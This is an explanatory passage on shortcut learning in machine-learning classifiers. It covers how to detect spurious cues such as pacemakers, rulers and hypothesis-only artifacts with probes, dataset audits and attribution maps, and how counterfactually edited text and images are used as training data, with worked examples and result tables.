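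The size of the change is hard to compare between cues. Weng and colleagues also tested networks that diagnosed a collapsed lung, with chest drains (tubes that treat the condition) as the cue. When drains perfectly predicted the label in training, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced data, yet editing changed the confidence by only 0.13, about the same as for the pacemaker network with balanced training. The right comparison is with a drain network with balanced training, where the change was much smaller, at 0.03.

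A small change in score after an edit to remove a cue can mean that the model ignores the cue or that the edit didn't fully remove it. Incomplete removal may explain why removing a drain lowered the skewed network's score by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22.

The edit can also change more than the intended feature. An image generator may have learned that pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together, so removing the pacemaker could also shrink the heart. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker classifier only on X-rays of diseased patients. Editing works better for small, local objects than for cues that affect the whole image, such as the type of scanner. Researchers can also use the edited images as training data.

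### When a cue is present but not used

A small invented example shows why the presence of a cue is not enough to establish a shortcut. Three networks classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Each network computes two internal values: $b$, which is $+1$ if the lesion has an irregular border and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $r$, which is $+1$ if a ruler is visible and $-1$ if not. A network classifies a lesion as malignant if its final score is positive.

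In this example, the border always gives the right diagnosis. The test set contains 50 malignant lesions, 45 of them with a ruler, and 50 benign ones, 5 of them with a ruler. The tester then erases the ruler from the 50 images that contain one:

| Final score | Ruler readable from internal numbers | Accuracy before editing | Diagnoses changed | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | Always | 100% | 0 of 50 | 0 |
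| $b + 2r$ | Always | 90% | 50 of 50 | 4 |
| $2b + r$ | Always | 100% | 0 of 50 | 2 |

All three networks detect the ruler perfectly, but the first does not use it and the second bases every diagnosis on it. The third uses the ruler, but this changes none of its diagnoses because the borders in this test are so clear. With a fainter border of $b = 0.3$, erasing the ruler would lower the third network's score from 1.6 to $-0.4$ and change its diagnosis. Counting changed predictions can therefore miss partial reliance that measuring changes in confidence reveals.

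Researchers often use a probe to find out what a network has encoded. They freeze the network, replace its last layer with a new one, and train only the new layer to predict the shortcut cue. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the cue, but the original last layer may have given it no weight.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, probed a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions. The probe predicted the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77 and skin colour with a score of 0.63. In this dataset, sex was almost useless for predicting malignancy and skin colour by itself was useless, so relying on either would have improved the network's predictions little. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and features that are useful for photographs in general may happen to carry such information. Drenkow and colleagues also point out that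 some information about an attribute may be relevant to the task, even in balanced data.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a network doesn't use the cue, because a simple layer can miss information stored in a complicated form. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines several detectors on the grounds that they give richer evidence together than any single measure. It analyzes the lists of numbers that a network produces for each image, so it can show whether they contain a cue, but a separate test is needed to show whether a classifier that uses those numbers relies on it.

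Brown and colleagues test whether a network uses the information about age that it encodes. They retrain the network several times with an additional output that predicts age, and vary this output's influence on training so that the network encodes more or less information about age. If the network's performance across ages changes with the amount encoded, it probably uses that information.

### Auditing a dataset before training

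A tester with a list of candidate cues can check the dataset before training any diagnostic model. Drenkow and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, developed G-AUDIT to do this. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026).

The audit uses each example's input, label, and recorded attributes, such as the patient's age or the year of collection. It calculates two scores for each attribute $A$. Utility is the mutual information $I(A;Y)$ between the attribute and the label $Y$, corrected for chance. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. To calculate it, the team trains the network to predict $A$, then computes the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high, because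 a shortcut must be both recoverable from the input and useful for predicting the label.

A network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease, so when the disease affects the input, the team trains a separate detector for each label. When the input affects the label, separating the data by label would create false links. Among patients who died, for instance, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

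For ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion photographs, the scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A utility of 0.05 is not negligible. A two-valued cue would have the same utility if it matched an evenly split label about 63% of the time. To estimate the damage such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark of known utility to images, trained a network on them, and reversed the link between mark and label in the test. When the mark's utility matched that of the top attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real cues are harder to see and rarely reverse completely.

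Image height was surprisingly easy to detect, given that the team had resized all the images to the same dimensions. The original height and width probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Achara and colleagues note that two of the collections in ISIC 2019 have different image sizes, 600 × 450 and 1024 × 1024 pixels. After resizing, their own networks still identified which collection an image came from with 99% accuracy.

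The audit ranked clinical specialty above the patient's race and sex in two of three tasks involving stigmatising language in doctors' notes. In a check against hundreds of trained models, an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that caused bias.

The audit can only examine attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a skin-lesion dataset from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic often put rulers in its photographs, and the two clinics used imaging systems of different quality. If the records listed the clinic but not the rulers, the audit could flag the clinic but not the rulers. A high score also doesn't show that an attribute is spurious. Age, for example, can be medically relevant, so an expert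 has to judge each attribute.

### Partial-input baselines

When a tester knows only that one part of the input shouldn't be enough to solve the task, they can train a model on that part alone and see whether it beats guessing.

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the premise describes a woman on a loading dock talking to two men, and the hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The premise implies the hypothesis, but a model that sees only the hypothesis should not be able to tell.

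*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple classifier performed well when trained on only the words and word pairs of the hypotheses, without the premises. The paper traces this to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, which encouraged habits in their wording. If many of them wrote contradictions by adding "not", for instance, a classifier could use that word to predict the label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a survey of ten natural language inference datasets. In six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label.

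Examples written by language models can also contain cues that give away the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested two classifiers trained only on SNLI hypotheses. On the SNLI test set, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, the simpler classifier scored 64% and the other, based on the language model BERT, scored 72%. On examples written by GPT-4, they scored 82% and 88%. GPT-4 apparently produced similar cues, and more consistently than the crowd workers who wrote the SNLI hypotheses.

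The hypothesis-only test reveals a cue in the dataset but doesn't show that a model with access to both sentences relies on it. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), a set of translated examples in languages with little training data, the best hypothesis-only approach averaged 44% accuracy, so the hypotheses did contain cues. But in two of the training set-ups, all but one of the models did better with both sentences, so those models had learned more than the cues in the hypotheses.

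A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a classifier that sees only one sentence of each pair scores near chance. For example, a model could use the number of words that the two sentences share, which the classifier can't count.

### Attribution maps and clustering

A tester can use attribution maps without first naming a suspected cue. An attribution map is a heat map of the image regions that supported a trained network's prediction. Some methods calculate how sensitive the prediction's score is to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the final score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share.

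Inspecting thousands of relevance maps one by one is impractical. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the maps to a low resolution and groups similar ones, so a person can look at a few typical maps from each group. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites the same work when describing image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures.

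Grouping can also help find images that a network is likely to get wrong. Achara and colleagues sorted maps into eight recurring patterns, measured the error rate for each pattern on half of the test images, and used these rates to rank the other half. They tried this with two networks on each of five datasets. The 20% of images ranked most likely to be wrong contained between 22% and 70% of all errors, versus 20% expected by chance. In eight of the ten cases, the share was below 35%.

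Even a good map shows only where the evidence is, so a person still has to recognise what the evidence is. In an X-ray from Weng and colleagues, the highlighted regions included the pacemaker but did not single it out. A doctor who didn't suspect the pacemaker might reasonably conclude that the network was examining the heart. Weng and colleagues argue that such explanations give limited help in recognising shortcuts, and cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues on cues that the user does not know about. They also note that explanations can be unstable and that the same prediction may have many different explanations.

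Some cues have no particular location. Compression artefacts, for example, can cover the whole image, so when a saliency map highlights a bird, the network may be recognising the bird or detecting the artefacts in that region.

### One attribute, several visual patterns

A tester may know the attribute behind a shortcut but not which visual patterns the network uses to detect it. A patient's sex, for example, can affect several parts of a chest X-ray. The main method from Achara and colleagues, published in August 2026, is designed to search for these unknown patterns, but the tester still has to name and label the attribute.

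The method compares maps from three networks. One is the network under test. Another learned the same task from approximately balanced data and serves as a reference, and the last learned to predict the attribute. The method divides each map into a grid of $56 \times 56$ cells and ranks the cells by importance. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings from the tested network, the attribute network and the reference. The method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear formula can predict from $w$, and correlates the remainders:

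$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(r_{u \mid w},\; r_{v \mid w}\right).$$

A high value means that the tested network attends to the same places as the attribute network in ways that the reference doesn't explain. Swapping the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives the corresponding score for agreement with the reference, called task alignment. The method then calculates how much each cell contributes to the two correlations and sorts the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns, which Achara and colleagues call shortcut groups.

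In the test for fluid around the lungs, the shortcut patterns appeared mainly around the breast shadow and in lower areas outside the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs. For tissue slides from different hospitals, both patterns were mostly spread out, perhaps because differences in staining and scanning affect the whole slide.

The riskiest fifth of the images contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, more than with ordinary maps in all ten cases. But low task alignment without any grouping found more errors in nine of the ten, while the shortcut score alone did little better than chance in several. Errors were therefore easier to predict from missing task evidence than from signs of a shortcut, and the groups are more useful for describing shortcuts than for finding mistakes.

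The highlighted regions do not prove what caused a network's prediction. A cell also counts towards the shortcut if both networks gave it less weight than expected. When Achara and colleagues covered the most important task regions in Waterbirds images, a vision transformer's accuracy fell by 18.5 points. Covering the same number of shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.1 points but didn't reduce the gap between groups, possibly because much of the background was still visible. The images selected as risky also varied between training runs. Two independently trained sets of networks agreed on 26% to 53% of the selected images, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

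For attributes that nobody has named, Achara and colleagues suggest starting with slice discovery. These methods use the model's errors, the available records, or similarities in the model's internal representation to search for subsets of the data on which it does badly. A person then looks at each subset, guesses what its members have in common, and tests that guess with balanced data or edited images. Methods that rely on errors need some images in which the cue and the label disagree. If the two always agree, a network that follows the cue makes no mistakes, so these methods have no subset to find.

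## Counterfactual text as training data

Counterfactual edits can test whether a trained model relies on a cue, and they can also be used as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, the researchers Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. They told the workers to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They then trained classifiers on the original and edited reviews, each with its own label. Researchers call such a dataset counterfactually augmented data.

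One reviewer complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 to 8, and changed nothing else. Other editors hinted at sarcasm by putting praise in quotation marks, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic".

### Why shared words cancel

A linear classifier shows what such a pair does to training. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, and a positive total means a positive review. With the logistic loss and all weights starting at zero, every review first pulls on the weights of its words with force 0.5, upwards if its label is $+1$ and downwards if it is $-1$:

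| Word | Pull from the original ($-1$) | Pull from the edited version ($+1$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| wildest | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| sports | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

If $x$ is the positive text and $x'$ the negative one, the total pull is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - x'),$$

which is zero for everything the two texts share. Suppose that most sports films in the collection got bad reviews. Ordinary training would give "sports" a negative weight, but here every sports review has a twin with the opposite label, so the word gains no weight at the start. If the classifier trained on this pair alone, the cancellation would last, because it would become equally confident about both versions. In a real collection it may be surer of one version than the other, which leaves the shared words a small net pull.

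The same calculation also cancels valid features that the editor didn't change. Nitish Joshi and He He give an example in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children are eating something, which follows from the premise. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which then contradicts the premise. But the number of children matches the premise in both versions, so a feature for matching numbers gets a pull of +0.5 from one and −0.5 from the other. A classifier trained only on pairs like this would accept a hypothesis about three children.

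Most texts contain several things an editor could change. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review and compared where they made changes. The overlap averaged about 26%, and only 16% for the longest reviews. The training set included only one of the two edits, so many valid features probably went unedited.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this narrow focus myopia and work out when it outweighs the benefit. An ideal linear classifier would put weights of total size $E$ on the valid features that editors change and $U$ on those they leave alone, and none on the cues. Ordinary training adds a weight of size $S$ on the cues. Training on the pairs removes both $S$ and $U$. The similarity of each classifier to the ideal one, measured as the cosine between their weights, is

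$$\text{ordinary: } \sqrt{\frac{E^2+U^2}{E^2+U^2+S^2}}, \qquad \text{augmented: } \sqrt{\frac{E^2}{E^2+U^2}}.$$

With invented values of $E=3$, $U=1$ and $S=2$, the similarity is 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.95 for augmented training. If the editors change only the weaker features, so that $E=1$ and $U=3$, the similarity stays at 0.85 for ordinary training but falls to 0.32 for augmented training. Fan and colleagues expect edits to work well for simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, where a few features carry most of the meaning. Joshi and He reach a similar conclusion with a different linear model, in which training on augmented data can give worse results than training on the originals alone if the edits cover too little of the valid signal.

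### Gains on film reviews

The first results fit the hopeful case. Kaushik and colleagues compared about 3,400 reviews, half of them edited versions of the other half, with the same number of ordinary reviews. They tested three kinds of classifier: a support vector machine, which is linear; a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text; and BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of other text. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews and on three outside collections:

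| Classifier | Training data | Ordinary film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Ordinary | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Support vector machine | Augmented | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Bi-LSTM | Ordinary | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | Augmented | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
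| BERT | Ordinary | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT | Augmented | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The large gains on edited reviews are weaker evidence than the results on outside collections, because the augmented training set contained edited reviews too. A BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the editing leaves traces. With two further classifiers, the study made fifteen comparisons on the outside collections, and training on the augmented data gave better results in fourteen.

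The linear classifier's weights also changed as expected from the cancellation argument. After training on the original reviews alone, it gave large weights to incidental words such as "romantic", which correlated with positive reviews, and "horror", which correlated with negative ones. Editors had no reason to change these words when they reversed a review's verdict, so they appeared under both labels in the combined data and stopped being predictive.

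In another test, the team deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained on what remained. Three of the classifiers still predicted the sentiment of complete reviews with 58% to 60% accuracy. The paper treats the remaining text as compatible with either label. If so, these classifiers were using spurious cues. But some of that text may have been opinion that the editors missed, and this test can't distinguish the use of such opinion from the use of spurious cues.

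### No advantage on sentence pairs

The same study had workers edit 1,666 training pairs from SNLI, the sentence-inference dataset. They changed each pair's hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. With the originals, this gave about 8,300 examples. The edits weakened the cues that let a classifier guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM scored 60% on ordinary SNLI when trained on ordinary data, but 44% when trained on the augmented set.

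Removing that cue did not make models better at inference in general. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on the augmented set, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the unedited originals alone. It tested them on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten other sources. Models trained on the augmented set did better than those trained on the small set of originals, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

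Part of the reason may be that an edited sentence repeats most of the original. The augmented set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Editing didn't clearly save time either. Workers in the original study spent about four minutes on each edited sentence, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one.

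One test appends "and false is not true" to a hypothesis, which leaves its meaning unchanged but adds a negation, which models tend to associate with contradiction. Models trained on the augmented set did worse on this test than models trained on either ordinary data or the unedited originals.

### Which edits, and how many

Joshi and He tested directly whether models learn only what editors change. They sorted the edits of SNLI into types and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type. The comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. They then measured accuracy on each type separately:

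| Type of edit in training | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary data) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

A model trained on examples edited by inserting words did better than the comparison model on insertions but much worse on the other two types of edit. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because those edits cover a wider range of changes. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose.

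Adding more edits of the same few types helped much less. On MNLI, augmented SNLI data gave better results than an equal amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept adding variety and gave better results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the two kinds of data performed about equally at around 1,000 examples, and adding more augmented data worsened results on an outside test.

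The benefit also depends on the model's pretraining. With the whole augmented set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI, compared with 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that stronger models benefit less from such edits.

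Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the problem with negation. Among SNLI hypotheses containing a word such as "no" or "not", contradictions were already the largest class, and the edits increased their share. Cancellation does not protect against an inserted "not", because the word appears in only one of the two versions and nothing offsets its effect on training. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with the edited data.

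### Training objectives meant to widen the focus

Most studies just add the edited texts to the training set, which discards the information about which original each one came from. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel use that information in an additional training objective. It rewards a model when the direction in which its output changes fastest lines up with the step from the original text to the edited one. This should direct the model towards the edited features more strongly than adding the texts alone.

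*Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to recover the neglected features. It treats the original and augmented data as two environments and adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first applies when rescaling the model's output would improve its fit in either environment, which favours features that work equally well in both. The second applies when the two versions of a text differ in the part of the model's internal representation that doesn't affect its prediction.

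These penalties raised BERT's average accuracy on three outside review collections from 89.0% to 90.1%, and RoBERTa's on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. On ordinary film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.7%.

The linear model doesn't explain these gains. A cue and an unedited valid feature both predict the label in the original data, and their correlations with the label both cancel in the pairs. A method that only compares the two environments therefore cannot distinguish them. The improvement may come from variety among the editors, since one editor may change a feature that another leaves alone.

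*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss, which makes the internal representations of texts with the same label more similar and those of texts with different labels less similar. A text and its edited version differ only in the edit, but the same batch also contains unrelated texts with the opposite label. To separate those, the model can use any feature that differs, including valid ones that the editor did not change. Larger batches contain more unrelated texts, which reduces the relative influence of the edit.

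Across four language models, this method beat every competing method on three of four outside datasets for each task, though some margins were slight. In principle, the unrelated texts also reintroduce the cues, because cues that correlate with the label differ between these texts too. The unedited examples contain both the neglected features and the cues, so it is hard to recover one without the other.

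### When language models write the edits

Machines can produce many more edits than crowd workers, and more varied ones, but someone has to check whether the label changed. Early programs replaced words using WordNet, a database of related words. In a comparison by Fan and colleagues, BERT averaged 85.4% on reviews from outside the training data when trained on the originals alone, and 89.0% when human edits were added. One set of automatic edits lowered the average to 81.2%, and another raised it to 86.8%.

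Later methods rewrote more of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to reviews, and the results beat human edits in some settings. With larger edits, the two versions share fewer valid features, but incidental cues may also change.

*CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) moved further from minimal editing. The task was to find the answer to a question in a given passage. For each question, the researchers retrieved a related passage and had language models with 6 to 20 billion parameters write a new question and answer for that passage. In a check of 50 examples from each of several generators, the two best produced fewer than 5% faulty examples, compared with about 20% for an earlier method.

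Adding these questions to the training data raised RoBERTa's average score on six outside datasets by 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the generator. Generators whose questions differed more from the originals generally gave larger gains. But the baseline model was trained without the roughly 50,000 to 70,000 added examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The cancellation argument hardly applies here, because a new question about a new passage shares little with the original.

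Language models still struggle to make minimal edits when the label depends on logic. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, counting an edit as successful if it changed a BERT classifier's prediction. With a single simple prompt, 40% to 53% of edits to SNLI hypotheses succeeded. When the models could criticise their own edits and try again up to five times, 68% to 77% succeeded, compared with at least 98% on film reviews.

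This measure can hide wrong labels. If the classifier wrongly treats "horror" as a sign of a bad review, changing "horror" to "romance" may flip its prediction without changing the reviewer's opinion. The edited text would then enter the training set with the wrong label and strengthen the cue that the method is supposed to remove. Some edits did seem to exploit quirks of one classifier. In news topic classification, about three quarters of the smallest model's edits flipped BERT's prediction, but for most versions of the method only a little over half flipped RoBERTa's.

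The team also trained classifiers on the smallest model's edits. The table compares them with human edits, and gives the best of six versions of *iFlip* separately for each column:

| Training data | Ordinary film reviews | Human-edited film reviews | Ordinary SNLI | SNLI with human-edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| With human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
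| With machine edits | 93.1% | 90.9% | 44.1% | 36.9% |

Wang and colleagues describe human edits as only marginally better than machine edits. That is true of the film reviews, but on SNLI the best machine edits trailed by 14 and 20 points, and several versions did worse than the originals alone. The baseline was also trained on fewer texts than the other two, so the table doesn't show how additional ordinary data would have compared.

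Generating edits with a model can save a lot of money. The human edits and checks in the original study cost $10,778, whereas the smallest model generated the edits for each of these tasks in one to eighteen hours on a single graphics processor. Written self-criticism was the slowest kind of feedback for every task.

A stricter check can reject bad edits before training. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) uses counterfactual pairs to teach a small language model to imitate a larger one, the teacher, when answering questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini keeps the question but edits the passage to support a different answer, such as another person or date. The edited passage enters the training set only if it passes a combined test of whether the teacher gives the intended answer and whether the passage makes that answer more predictable. The second part matters because a model that can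 answer without the passage need not learn to use it.

With 32 pairs, this raised exact-match accuracy on the trivia collection TriviaQA by an average of 8.8 points for T5-family models, compared with training on unedited examples under the same small budget. The question is identical in both versions, so by the cancellation argument it can't predict which answer is right, and the small model has to use the passage. But the edits are again narrow, mostly replacing one name, date or number with another. The teacher's check also doesn't guarantee a correct label, since the teacher may rely on shortcuts too.

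## Counterfactual images as training data

A crowd worker can reverse the sentiment of a film review by changing one word, but making a counterfactual version of a photograph means redrawing part of it. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the editor has to decide which pixels belong to the bird and what to put in their place.

The editor can change the cue and keep the label, for example by moving a gull from the sea to a forest. Alternatively, the editor can change the core feature and flip the label, for example by replacing the gull with a woodpecker over the same sea, which makes the label "landbird". Xu and colleagues used the first idea by penalising their sound model for changing its answer when the digit's colour changed.

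Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the original images. Each kind of edit turns agreement into disagreement, because it changes either the background or the label but not both. The copies therefore agree only 5% of the time. With one copy for each original, the overall agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) = 0.5,$$

so the background no longer predicts the label.

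If the waterbird photographs also carry a watermark, changing the background leaves the watermark linked to the label, so a network can still use it. Changing the bird, and the label with it, breaks the label's link to everything the copy shares with the original, including the watermark. By the cancellation argument, this also includes any part of the core feature that the editor left unchanged.

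### Masking and infilling

The simplest way to make such an image is to cut out a region and fill the hole. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, did this for both kinds of edit. They used images in which people had already marked the object. Let $r$ be 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and let $\hat{x}$ be the filling. The two edited images are

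$$x_{\text{object removed}} = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot\hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{background changed}} = r\odot x + (1-r)\odot\hat{x},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second image keeps its label $y$. In the first, no new object replaces the old one, so the team labelled it "not $y$" and added the loss $-\log(1-p(y))$, which grows if the network still sees the old class.

They tested networks on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has extra test versions with swapped backgrounds:

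| Images added to training | Original test images | Background from a random other class | Background from the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| Object removed, hole filled by a generative network | 80.5% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| Both of these | 81.2% | 58.2% | 54.2% |
| Object removed, hole filled with background tiles | 81.9% | 46.5% | 45.9% |

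Shuffling the background raised accuracy more than removing the object did, but it reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds less. The next class's background raised the predicted probability of that class by 10.1 percentage points with no added images, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with removed objects. Chang and colleagues think shuffling also helped because it gave the network more pictures of the objects themselves.

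Filling the hole left by a removed object with a tiled pattern made the network worse, perhaps because the repetition was an easy sign of "not $y$". The shape of the hole can also reveal the object's class, since a bird-shaped patch still suggests a bird, so the team cut out rectangles when they removed objects.

Masking works only when the core feature and the cue occupy different pixels. This is true of a bird and its background, but not of compression traces or the effects of a patient's sex on an X-ray.

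### Diffusion editing and causal graphs

Diffusion editing, which Weng and colleagues used to remove pacemakers from X-rays, doesn't require anyone to mark the region to be edited. Either a classifier or a written prompt can guide the edit. Adding more noise at the start allows larger changes but preserves less of the original image. The method depends on the generator being able to change the requested feature without changing others that usually occur with it.

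A third method starts with a graph of causes. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used one for RadCF, a generator of edited chest X-rays. Their main version has four recorded attributes: the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. The image is a function of these attributes $a$ and a remainder $u$, which stands for everything else about that image:

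$$x = f(a, u).$$

To edit a real image $x$, the generator first infers the remainder, $u = f^{-1}(x, a)$. It then replaces the attributes $a$ with new values $a'$ and computes the new image, $x' = f(a', u)$. If one attribute influences another in the graph, editing the first can also change the second. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs may be less mobile, so adding fluid can also change how the X-ray was taken.

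The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both an attribute and the image. Suppose that intensive-care patients usually have breathing tubes and are X-rayed lying down, but the graph includes neither intensive care nor tubes. The generator may learn that X-rays taken lying down contain tubes, and add one whenever it changes an image to that view. A tester would then attribute the tube's effect to the view.

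Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone cannot test this assumption, but they did check whether the remainder, $u$, was independent of the attributes. In one version of the generator, a simple classifier could still predict the view from $u$ with an AUC of 0.967. If $u$ were independent of the view, the AUC would be 0.5.

### Erasing what the network relies on

These methods require a person to name or mark the feature. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead use the network's own behaviour to choose the region. They argue that a network may recognise a swan by its head alone, although the neck and wings would also identify it.

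The method picks a competing class from those the network considers most likely and divides the image into regions. At each step, it masks the region whose removal most favours the competing class, until the prediction changes or the search reaches its limit. It keeps the mask only if it weakens the network's preference for the right class and leaves the object recognisable. It then fills the gaps with a mixture of blurred, coarse and average-coloured versions of the image, keeps the original label, and trains the network on both the original and the edited image. The team reports that a CLIP model gained 5.70% in accuracy on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions.

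The search doesn't distinguish a cue from a core feature, so the method must require that the object stay recognisable. Training weakens the background cue if the search erases the lake around a swan, but erasing the whole swan leaves a picture of a lake labelled "swan", which Chang and colleagues would have labelled "not a swan".

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD, also uses the network to find the edit, but a teacher judges the result. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call the classifier under repair the student. The teacher can be a person or a program. The algorithm runs as follows:

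1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$ and choose a different target label.
2. Edit the image with the aim of making the student give the target label.
3. Show the teacher both images and ask whether the core feature has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training set with its old label $y$.
5. After a pass through the data, retrain the student and repeat.

For example, a student may have learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. An edit meant to turn "blond" into "not blond" may produce a blond man. The teacher labels the new picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the picture joins the training set with that label. Nobody has to suspect beforehand that the student relies on gender, because the teacher only needs to recognise blond hair.

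If the edit really darkens the hair, the student has used the core feature. The CFKD paper describes adding such images with the new label, but its pseudocode adds only the edits that failed to change the core feature. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) also discards edits that change the core feature. In that version, CFKD adds only images in which a cue has changed and the label stays the same.

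Ordinary validation images contain the same cue as the training images, so the team also needed another way to decide when to stop. They measured the share of edits to validation images in which the teacher agreed that the core feature had changed. This share should rise as the student stops responding to changes in the cue.

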